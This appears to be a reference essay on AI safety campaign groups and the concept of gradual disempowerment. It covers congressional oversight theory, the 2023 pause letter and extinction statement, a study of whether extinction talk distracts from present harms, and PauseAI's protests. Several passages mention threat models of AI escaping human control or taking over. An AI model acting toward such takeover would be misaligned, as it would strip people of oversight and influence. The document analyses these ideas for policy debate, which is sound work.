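# AI safety campaigners and the warning about gradual disempowerment

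## How legislators learn of a harm, and why a slow one goes unreported

AI safety campaigners are organisations that try to persuade the public and governments that advanced artificial intelligence could do very great harm, and that the law should restrain the companies building it. A few existed before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but significant public campaigning began in 2023. They publish open letters, hold protests, brief legislators, buy advertising and, more recently, spend money on elections. They focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

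The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that May. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers to protest and lobby for a halt to frontier development. ControlAI, a London group, briefs legislators individually and asks them to back binding limits on the most powerful systems. Encode began as a youth movement and now promotes AI bills in Congress and the American states. Public First, which two former members of Congress set up in 2025, supports candidates who favour regulation, partly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on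 elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Most of the early warnings were about acute catastrophe, meaning a sudden, recognisable disaster that AI causes, such as an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack or a takeover. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, without any AI seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and buy things. If AI does the work, that need weakens, and people's votes and spending may lose influence too. Unlike an acute catastrophe, which has a date and victims, gradual disempowerment might have neither until very late.

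A gradual loss of influence might even look like good fortune. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people keep their wealth while their say in economic decisions shrinks, and rapid growth may hide the change. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, considers the people who hand decisions over to AI. A financial firm whose AI traders beat its rivals, or a politician whose AI advisers help win an election, experiences success and no loss. 80,000 Hours is very unsure how likely any of this is, and one objection it lists is that advanced AI might itself help people solve the problem. Even with the probability unsettled, one can ask who would report such a loss if it were under way, and to whom.

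### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators cannot watch everything that a government does. The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight by the US Congress. In police-patrol oversight, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) quotes them, Congress "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations of its goals. The yearly hearings at which appropriations subcommittees question the heads of agencies are an example. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress waits for complaints. It sets up procedures through which citizens and organised groups can inspect an agency's decisions, accuse it of departing from what Congress wanted, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

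The 1984 article defended Congress. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) summarises it as claiming that legislators who make little visible effort to monitor agencies may still control them, because interest groups and constituents will complain about misbehaviour and the prospect of a complaint deters some of it.

Legislators have clear reasons to like the arrangement. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, define an alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that reaches the boss free or nearly free because someone else has paid for the monitoring. Outsiders can also follow more decisions than a committee could, and in more depth. Alarms also bring legislators credit at elections. Kamarck (2016), of the Brookings Institution, cites Morris Fiorina's point that routine monitoring takes time and wins few votes, whereas the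 response to a scandal makes headlines. Patrols also need staff, and on her figures the standing committees of the House lost 800 of about 2,050 staff between 1994 and 1995 and had recovered few of them by 2009.

The 2014 scandal over American veterans' care gives an idea of the timing. In March 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, reported on scheduling and backlogs in veterans' services. An average benefit claim had taken 161 days in fiscal 2009 and 260 in fiscal 2012. By Kamarck's account, Congress acted a year later, after journalists had investigated the department and told the story of Barry Coates, a veteran whose cancer had gone undiagnosed. The two problems were not quite the same, since the 260 days were for benefit claims and the scandal was about waits for hospital care. Still, routine oversight had found trouble in the department,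 and legislators did not act until the press reported an individual patient's case.

Fire-alarm oversight therefore depends on someone outside the legislature noticing the harm, being able to say what it is and who is causing it, and having a reason to spend time complaining. Even noticing is hard for some groups. In the model that Bawn discusses, an organised interest such as a producers' association knows without extra effort what an agency's proposal would do, while an unorganised one, such as consumers, has to work to find out.

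The incentive to complain is also one-sided. Drawing on work by the economist Canice Prendergast, Cameron and Gordon note that an agency's clients protest when it refuses them a benefit and keep quiet when it grants one, whether or not they were entitled to it. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied improper payments, which are payments that US agencies should not have made or made in the wrong amount. These came to $247 billion in fiscal 2022. Few people who are overpaid report it, so agencies learn of such errors through a form of patrol, auditing a sample of the previous year's payments.

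So a quiet legislature has not necessarily learned that all is well. Silence is informative only where somebody stood to gain by speaking.

### Why large groups rarely complain

A harm can be serious in total and still give no single person much reason to act. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not organise to pursue a shared interest, even if they all agree on the aim and the means, unless somebody compels them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part. At the time, the common belief across the social sciences was that people with a shared interest would organise to pursue it.

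If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, and in a large group one more contributor almost never decides the outcome. Suppose a change in the law would be worth $10 million in total, shared equally among a group's members, and campaigning for it would cost any one of them $1,000. In a group of ten, each member would gain $1 million, so any of them would profit from campaigning alone. In a group of a million, each would gain only $10, so nobody would profit from campaigning alone, even though the group's total gain would far exceed the cost.

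In *collective action*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, Olson (2008) lists groups that his theory predicts will stay unorganised. No major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for them. The unemployed are not organised anywhere, and most taxpayers and most poor people do not belong to a body that acts for them. A group can organise if it is small enough for its members to bargain with one another, as the few large firms in an industry can. It can also organise if it has what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. For example, a union may control access to jobs, and a medical association may supply journals, referrals and insurance.

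Gradual disempowerment would be a diffuse harm, spread so thinly over many people that few would notice it or have reason to organise against it. Only a few companies build frontier AI, and each has a great deal at stake in any rule. On Olson's argument, we would expect legislators to hear early and often from these companies and very little from anyone else.

The environmental movement is the usual counterexample to Olson's theory. It grew large in the years after his book appeared, on behalf of people who mostly never joined it. Olson allowed that altruists might act for a group's sake, though he thought this was usually of no practical importance, and he conceded that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic organisations. The AI safety groups also fall outside what his theory explains well. Their donors and volunteers give money and time to make a complaint that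 most of the people concerned would not make for themselves. But legislators can still ask whom the groups represent, which nobody asks a veteran who cannot get an appointment.

### Focusing events and creeping crises

A disaster can bring about much of the organising that Olson thought so unlikely. Environmental campaigners had one in 1969, when television cameras filmed dead seabirds on the beaches after an oil spill off Santa Barbara. Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. John Kingdon brought the phrase into the study of policymaking in the 1980s. In the 1990s Thomas Birkland narrowed it to events that are sudden and fairly rare, that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, that strike a particular place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. The last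 condition is important for outsiders because officials and industry then have no chance to settle the matter among themselves first. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the House Energy and Commerce Committee opened an investigation without anyone having to persuade its members that something had happened.

A creeping crisis has no such moment. Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard developed the concept around 2020 to describe a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and across places. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities only partly address it. Antibiotic resistance is a good example. People die of resistant infections every day, but each dies of a particular infection in a particular hospital, and there is no date on which the drugs stopped working. Experts have known about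 the problem for decades, but on any given day other problems are more urgent.

Gradual disempowerment would be harder to report than antibiotic resistance, which has a death toll that epidemiologists can estimate and campaigners can publicize. Handing decisions to software may make services quicker and cheaper, and people might not notice that they had lost influence until they tried to use it.

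People do sometimes report harm from automation. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated demands for money that many of them did not owe. They complained, lawyers and journalists took up their cases, and the affair ended in a royal commission. But Robodebt had identifiable victims, who had letters as evidence. Harm is harder to report when an automated system works and leaves no such victims.

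### Five requirements of an alarm

The yardstick that follows is this reference's own and does not come from the literature. An alarm about AI, or about anything else, has to meet five requirements before a legislature is likely to act on it:

1. There is evidence that something is happening.
2. The alarm names a harm and its cause.
3. The recipient believes the messenger.
4. The recipient has the power to respond.
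5. There is an action for the recipient to take.

The 2014 alarm over veterans' health care met all of these conditions. Veterans had died while on waiting lists for care, and one department, the Department of Veterans Affairs, was answerable. CNN and the department's own inspector general both reported the facts. Congress had authority over the department, and the Congressional Research Service records that members of both parties investigated and then passed legislation.

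Organised campaigners' greatest weakness is that legislators may not believe them. Cameron and Gordon imagine an association of civil engineers that gives the nation's bridges a failing grade every year, whatever their condition, because engineers gain from repairs. Voters should ignore the grade unless they can easily check the evidence behind it or a source they trust has checked it. An organisation whose whole purpose is to warn about AI is in roughly the same position as the engineers, and its sincerity does not help much because legislators cannot observe it. Warning too often is a related danger. In research on American courts that Cameron and Gordon review, a dissenting judge can alert a higher court to a bad ruling, but the higher court may stop paying attention to a judge who dissents over every small deviation.

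Bawn, summarising a model by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, gives three reasons to believe an interested source: it has made a sacrifice, it would be penalised for lying, or its preferences are known to match the listener's. A volunteer who gives up weekends to protest has made a sacrifice, and an established institute would risk its reputation by lying, but neither is a substitute for evidence that a sceptic could check.

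Congress's power to correct a problem is easy to overrate. Ban and Hill chose to study improper payments partly because hardly anyone defends them. Members of both parties have held scores of hearings on the subject and passed five statutes. An agency's rate of improper payments fell on average in the years after a committee called its witness to testify, but only by about a tenth of the 1% annual reduction that the White House budget office has cited as a success. Across the programmes that audit their payments, the mean rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021. The exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because committees do not pick agencies at random, although Ban and Hill found no earlier trend that predicted which agencies would face hearings. If Congress has this much trouble with a problem that almost everyone wants to correct, it is unlikely to find it easier to act on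 a trend that many voters welcome.

### A benefits agency over six years

Imagine a public agency where people decide every claim for a disability benefit. Each year the agency gives an AI system 40% of the cases that people still decide. People decide 60% of cases after the first year, 36% after the second, and about 5% after the sixth. The law permits every step. Claimants wait days instead of months, the agency costs less to run, and the programme is popular.

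Raising an alarm gets harder because each annual cut is smaller than the last. The first takes 40 percentage points off the share of cases that people decide, and the sixth takes off three. A journalist looking for a dramatic change would find it in the first year, when people still decide most cases and there is least to worry about. By the time people decide almost no cases, the annual change is too small for a headline.

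Claimants whom the system refuses would complain from the beginning, to an appeals tribunal or their representative's local office, that their own cases were wrongly decided. The agency would correct those decisions, and perhaps the software faults behind them, and each correction would strengthen its argument for the next staff cut. If the new system makes fewer mistakes than the old caseworkers did, complaints will fall year by year as people do less of the work. A legislator who relies on complaints to detect problems would take the decline as good news, which it would be as far as accuracy is concerned.

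The caseworkers would see the change itself. They are few enough to organise and probably have a union, and in the first two years they would take their case to managers, ministers and friendly legislators. But legislators would hear a complaint about jobs from people who stand to lose them, which the agency can answer with retraining and a promise of no compulsory redundancies. If staffing follows the caseload, an agency that began with 1,000 caseworkers would have 47 after six years, so the union would be weakest when its warning was most relevant.

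Taxpayers save money and have nothing to report. Auditors would check for errors, delays and costs, all of which are falling. In the United States, many such agencies are run by the states, where watchdog groups and reporters follow agencies less closely than they do in Washington. Legislators can already see the shorter queues but cannot yet see any harm. Cameron and Gordon argue more generally that when voters observe a policy before its consequences, a politician has reason to choose the popular policy even when he knows it is the worse one.

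The harm is that after six years hardly anyone in the agency has recent experience of deciding a claim. Officials may no longer understand the system well enough to change what it does, a possibility that 80,000 Hours raises about public services generally. Few people remain in the agency who could recognise an improper instruction and refuse to carry it out. None of this injures a claimant in the sixth year. The first person to suffer might be a new minister in the eighth year who wants to change the entitlement rules and finds that only the software supplier can tell them what the change would do.

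The example fails an unexpected one of the five requirements, because nobody can name a harm while it is still easy to prevent. The agency's own records contain evidence from the first year, and the legislature has full authority. In that year the legislature could require that people go on deciding a fixed share of cases, and the agency would still have the staff to do it. In the seventh year, the same requirement would mean recruiting and training a workforce from almost nothing, and explaining to voters why their claims were going to take longer. There is also no offence to charge anybody with. McCubbins and Schwartz's alarm is an accusation that an agency has violated the legislature's goals, and this agency has met them.

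A patrol would be better at catching a slow harm. The legislature could order the agency to publish each year the share of cases that people decide, and to test whether its staff could take over if the system failed. Kamarck has proposed a standing Congressional Oversight Office, staffed by civil servants who would look for problems in the executive before they became crises. Such an office could count human decisions, but it would need a reason to count them as well as errors and costs. The claimants, caseworkers and auditors in the example have little cause to give it one, so that task falls to organisations that complain on other people's behalf.

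## The two open letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. By the end of May, two American non-profits had published open letters about what such models might lead to. The Future of Life Institute named several of the harms that make up gradual disempowerment and asked for a specific response. The Center for AI Safety, whose statement was signed by the heads of three leading AI companies, mentioned none of those harms and did not request any particular action.

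### The request for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and for a while the list of signatories included people who had never signed. The letter had more than 1,100 names when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, and 27,565 by 5 May.

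The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would agree on safety protocols for independent auditors to check. The institute also called for longer-term policies, including a regulator dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

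The institute gave its reasons as four questions. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda on a vast scale, whether they should automate every job, even the satisfying ones, whether they should build nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation.

The questions about jobs and obsolescence are close to what Kulveit and colleagues described two years later, but the letter does not connect the loss of work with a loss of influence over governments and markets, so a reader could take the question about jobs to be only about unemployment. The institute also treated all four matters as decisions, which it said "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Gradual disempowerment would not require any tech leader to make such a decision, because it would result from small choices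 that employers, agencies and customers each made to suit themselves.

A pause in training addresses the question about losing control better than the one about jobs. It would have delayed the next generation of models, but the institute said explicitly that people could keep using systems already on the market. A benefits agency that was handing over 40% of its remaining cases to AI every year could have continued throughout the six months. Only the last item on the policy list is directly relevant to such an agency. It calls for well-funded institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will cause, "especially to democracy", but doesn't specify what they would do.

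The best-known signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Signing did not always mean agreeing with the letter. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They received contributions from 37 and spoke to 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

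Many of the 37 worried more about misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that the sample is small and limited to people who chose to reply, and it leaves out everyone who refused to sign. Still, the replies suggest that a legislator should have read the number of signatures as a measure of unease about the speed of AI development rather than of how many experts expected a catastrophe.

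One signatory, the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola, told Struckman and Kupiec that many people in the field take the pragmatic view that regulation has to wait for a first catastrophe. On that view, a harm that never causes a catastrophe would never be regulated.

### Twenty-two words about extinction

The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, later told Canadian MPs that he had initiated it. The statement is a single sentence, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

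Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached several of the big laboratories, where some employees signed it. More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers also avoided the trouble with false names by confirming each signature by email or in person, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

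The organisers deliberately kept the text short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of interventions "dilutes the message", and that the organisers wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and remedies. He believed that many people in the field were worried but admitted it only in private. Krueger told the MPs that researchers had feared talking about extinction would harm their careers. The center's stated purpose was to create common knowledge, meaning that worried experts would know about one another and everyone else would know about them too. That purpose did not require a policy proposal, only wording that very few worried experts would refuse to sign.

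By that standard the May statement succeeded. Bengio and Russell signed both it and the March letter, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the May statement, probably because signing the March letter would have meant having to stop training or explain why they hadn't. The May statement committed them to nothing. Their signatures were still valuable as evidence because, unlike a campaign group, they had a commercial interest in the technology and appeared to be speaking against that interest.

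The May statement left out much of the earlier letter's content, including its references to jobs, obsolescence and democracy. It names extinction as the harm and "AI" as the cause, without mentioning any company or practice, and contains no request for action.

Taken literally, the sentence covers a slow extinction as well as a fast one. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who signed it, has since written about existential risks that accumulate. But the sentence's only comparisons are to pandemics and nuclear war, which both have a beginning and a death toll, so most readers probably pictured an acute catastrophe. The sentence also does not cover the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people survive in comfort but have little say.

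The Center for AI Safety did mention disempowerment elsewhere, in its press release. There, Hendrycks lists it with malicious use and misinformation as an immediate risk and treats the threat to human existence separately, as something that future systems might pose. Krueger, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has since linked the two. He told the Canadian MPs that he would expect AI to replace people throughout society even if the companies kept control of superintelligent systems, with near-total unemployment and political power passing to systems that decide too fast for people to take part. Obsolescence reappeared in the campaigners' joint texts in the October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

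### What the letters changed

No company announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, and he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. After the six months ended, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he thought were caught in a "race to the bottom". His colleague Anthony Aguirre objected in the institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) that the companies acknowledged a pause might be needed but would not say when or how it might happen.

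The press covered both letters widely, and governments began to take advanced AI seriously in the same year. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris in early May, and on 16 May Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation. The extinction statement came later, so it cannot have caused either event. The pause letter came earlier and may have contributed. However, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also been released by then and millions of people were using them, so senators would have had good reason to question Altman even if nobody had written a letter.

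The best evidence of influence is an open letter from the European Parliament (2023), in which twelve members working on the European Union's AI Act wrote that they had taken note of the institute's letter. They shared some of its concerns, rejected some of its "more alarmist statements", and agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They committed to writing rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. They also asked Biden and the president of the European Commission to convene a global summit. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit* dates this request to 17 April, less than four weeks after the date on the pause letter.

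Much of what they wanted came about. The AI Act contains rules for general-purpose models, and governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 for a summit on AI safety. But the members said they were reconsidering because powerful AI had arrived and the public could easily use it, and they mentioned the letter only afterwards. National governments had already put general-purpose AI into their draft of the act in December 2022, and Britain called the summit. The pause letter may well have hastened the members' decision and made it easier to defend, but it is much harder to argue that the rules or the summit depended on it.

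The members of Parliament were also selective, taking up the call for attention and the idea of governing the most powerful models but not the pause. Their letter does not address the automation of work or the institutions meant to protect democracy from disruption.

The effect of the extinction statement is harder to trace because it contained no request that a government could grant. It seems to have changed what people could say in public without embarrassment. The newsletter *AI 14 a very good sentence* recorded that when the question of extinction came up at the White House that week, this time nobody laughed. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public and its institutions assess risk, relates that existential risk was then discussed at the White House and in Downing Street before the Bletchley summit. Hinton's resignation had already been in the news for weeks, so the change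 can't be credited to the statement alone.

Ordinary people seem to have been less affected. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that internet searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low despite both letters and the summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. The finding supports the researchers' own argument that campaigners should talk about more familiar harms, and people can worry about something without searching for it. Still, if the letters had set off a wave of public interest, it should have shown up in the searches.

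### The charge that extinction talk is a distraction

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who study the harm that AI already does. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, compared the industry's warnings to the villain's disguise in a Scooby-Doo cartoon. The Columbia Journalism Review quoted her as saying that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster so that nobody would look at their data theft, energy use and biased systems. Timnit Gebru, who had written a paper with Bender on the dangers of large language models, accused the Future of Life Institute of promoting science fiction. That paper is the first work the institute's pause letter cites as evidence of risk. In June 2023 a Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called existential-risk narratives fearmongering and unconstructive.

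The institute replied in its FAQs that it was also concerned about present harms, including discrimination, the concentration of economic power and the effects on workers, and that the challenges were not mutually exclusive. This fairly describes its own position, but a group can care about two problems and still draw everyone's attention to one of them.

"Distraction" can mean several things, and the evidence for each differs. One meaning is an accusation about motives. An essay in Undark suggests that the people who build AI give up far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harms they already cause. That suspicion is reasonable for the extinction statement, which committed the companies to nothing, but it fits the pause letter poorly, because few people at the leading laboratories signed it and it would have delayed those laboratories by six months.

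A different complaint is that committees have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so a summit on catastrophe may take the place of work on discrimination. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords made a related point when it called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. Another possible worry is that people who hear that AI could kill everyone might stop caring that it could cost them a job or a loan.

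Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the worry about the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

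Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The extinction headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

If extinction talk distracts people, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the results. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

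| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

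Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of those is statistically significant after the correction. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points (about a twentieth of the scale) in the second study, narrowly misses the 5% threshold. If real, it would be the effect that the critics predicted, but the third study did not reproduce it. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the third study is still compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points, so it makes a large distraction effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

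Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Their worries about immediate harms were much stronger to begin with, which may be why a few headlines did not displace them.

The experiments have limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same survey, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage. The control group read nothing, so part of any increase may have come from reading about any danger of AI, rather than extinction in particular. The participants came from an online panel and were not legislators, editors or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in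 individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. In a statement from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Hoes claimed only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

The immediate harms in these experiments included bias, misinformation and job losses, and the existential ones were catastrophes that might follow if AI escaped human control. Gradual disempowerment begins with the immediate harms and could end as badly as the catastrophes. The results therefore also give little indication of whether hearing about sudden extinction makes people more or less ready to notice a slow loss of influence. I suspect it makes little difference to ordinary readers, but nobody has shown this.

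### Why some people reject the statement

Most Americans surveyed about the extinction statement agree with it. In an early survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. To find out why people disagreed, the group asked a new sample of 1,101 American adults to explain their answers. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and one answer could count under several themes.

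The most common objection, in 36% of the answers, was that other problems were more important. Many people rejected the statement's comparison and wrote that AI was nowhere near as serious as nuclear war or a pandemic. Others named climate change, which the statement does not mention. This objection was more common among younger people (43%) than older people (28%). The comparison was meant to convey the scale of the danger, but it gave some readers of the statement a reason to reject it. A few of them might have accepted a statement that called AI dangerous without ranking it against other risks.

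Another 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought that it was not a threat yet. One person pointed out that Siri could not even take dictation reliably. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people treated AI's present weakness as reason enough not to worry yet, as though there would be time to act once it became strong. About 9% were confident that AI would remain under human control, often because people program it.

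These percentages are rough. The sample was not weighted to match the population, and people may not know why they hold an opinion, in which case they partly invent the reasons they give. People who object to the one sentence, including those who find talk of extinction absurd, may also still support regulation.

The objections "not yet" and "under our control" would both be awkward for anyone warning about gradual disempowerment. In the benefits agency, "not yet" would be accurate in the first year, which is also the best time to act. The system would also remain under human control in the sense these respondents seem to have had in mind, because it would do what its programmers intended, even once hardly any staff were left who could decide a claim without it.

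Some of those who disagreed were worried about something other than extinction. One thought governments using AI against their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue system. A few specialists have a similar complaint. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, asked what the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was, and one respondent answered that people attribute it to rogue AI instead of to "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Although single answers cannot establish how common such a view is, they show that a person could reject the 2023 statement, or criticize the usual picture of catastrophe, out of concern about a danger the statement's 22 words left out.

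## PauseAI, Stop AI and the small protests of 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur who had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, put his job as chief executive of a software firm on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. He wanted people who would keep campaigning, whereas supporters of that year's open letters were only asked to sign them.

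PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty, signed by every member of the United Nations, to set up an international AI safety agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would have to approve large training runs and, separately, the release of finished models. Developers could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A model counts as more powerful if it has over 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is likely to outperform GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in scans, would be exempt. PauseAI's pause has no end date, unlike the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute had asked for, and would be permanent if nobody learned to make such systems safe.

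PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two routes to a pause. A few countries could begin negotiating a treaty that others later joined, as happened with blinding laser weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or one company in the chip supply chain could stop. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, and TSMC makes them, relying on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Protests are meant to bring press coverage and recruits for either route. The recruits then write to and meet politicians until some feel responsible enough to act.

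In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of the group's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, put more weight on votes. They argue that a legislator can believe a briefing about AI and still do nothing, because none of her constituents has asked her to act. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them in February 2026 but wanted more public support. They borrow the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, and they see a protest as a way to show that some voters do want action.

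This is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's advice to its volunteers that a one-person protest can have a big impact if the press reports it. A lone protester may well get a subject into a newspaper, but if legislators are counting voters, a tiny crowd could persuade them that hardly anyone cares about it.

### Small crowds from Brussels to Seoul

The first protests were tiny. PauseAI lists thirteen protests of its own between May 2023 and February 2024, beginning with four days outside Google DeepMind's London office. On 23 May 2023 about five people went to Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Protesters at both places asked for an international summit on pausing AI development.

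The British government met part of that request on 7 June, when it announced an AI safety summit, a day before PauseAI protested in Parliament Square to demand one. Members of the European Parliament had been asking for a summit since April, so the protesters, a few dozen at most, are unlikely to have prompted the decision. In July volunteers stood outside the Foreign Office in London and urged the UN Security Council to halt the largest training runs. The Council held its first meeting on AI that month but did not order a halt. PauseAI also protested outside the summit at Bletchley Park in November, where governments acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. Meindertsma called their declaration a small first step and asked for binding treaties.

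In February 2024 protesters gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, partly because the company had relaxed its ban on military uses. On 13 May, shortly before the AI summit in Seoul, there were protests in thirteen countries, according to *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024). PauseAI's protests had spread quickly but remained small. Even in London, where its crowds were usually the largest, none had drawn 50 people by the spring of 2025. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes one explanation from Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US: people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting."

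The governments in Seoul did not agree to a pause, but Google and other companies signed voluntary safety commitments there. A year later, PauseAI based a much more specific complaint on those commitments.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* (2025), the company published the model's first safety report almost a month later, and the report did not mention any external testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to external testers but did not name them. It would not tell reporters whether governments had been involved. PauseAI concluded that Google had broken one of its Seoul commitments outright and another in spirit.

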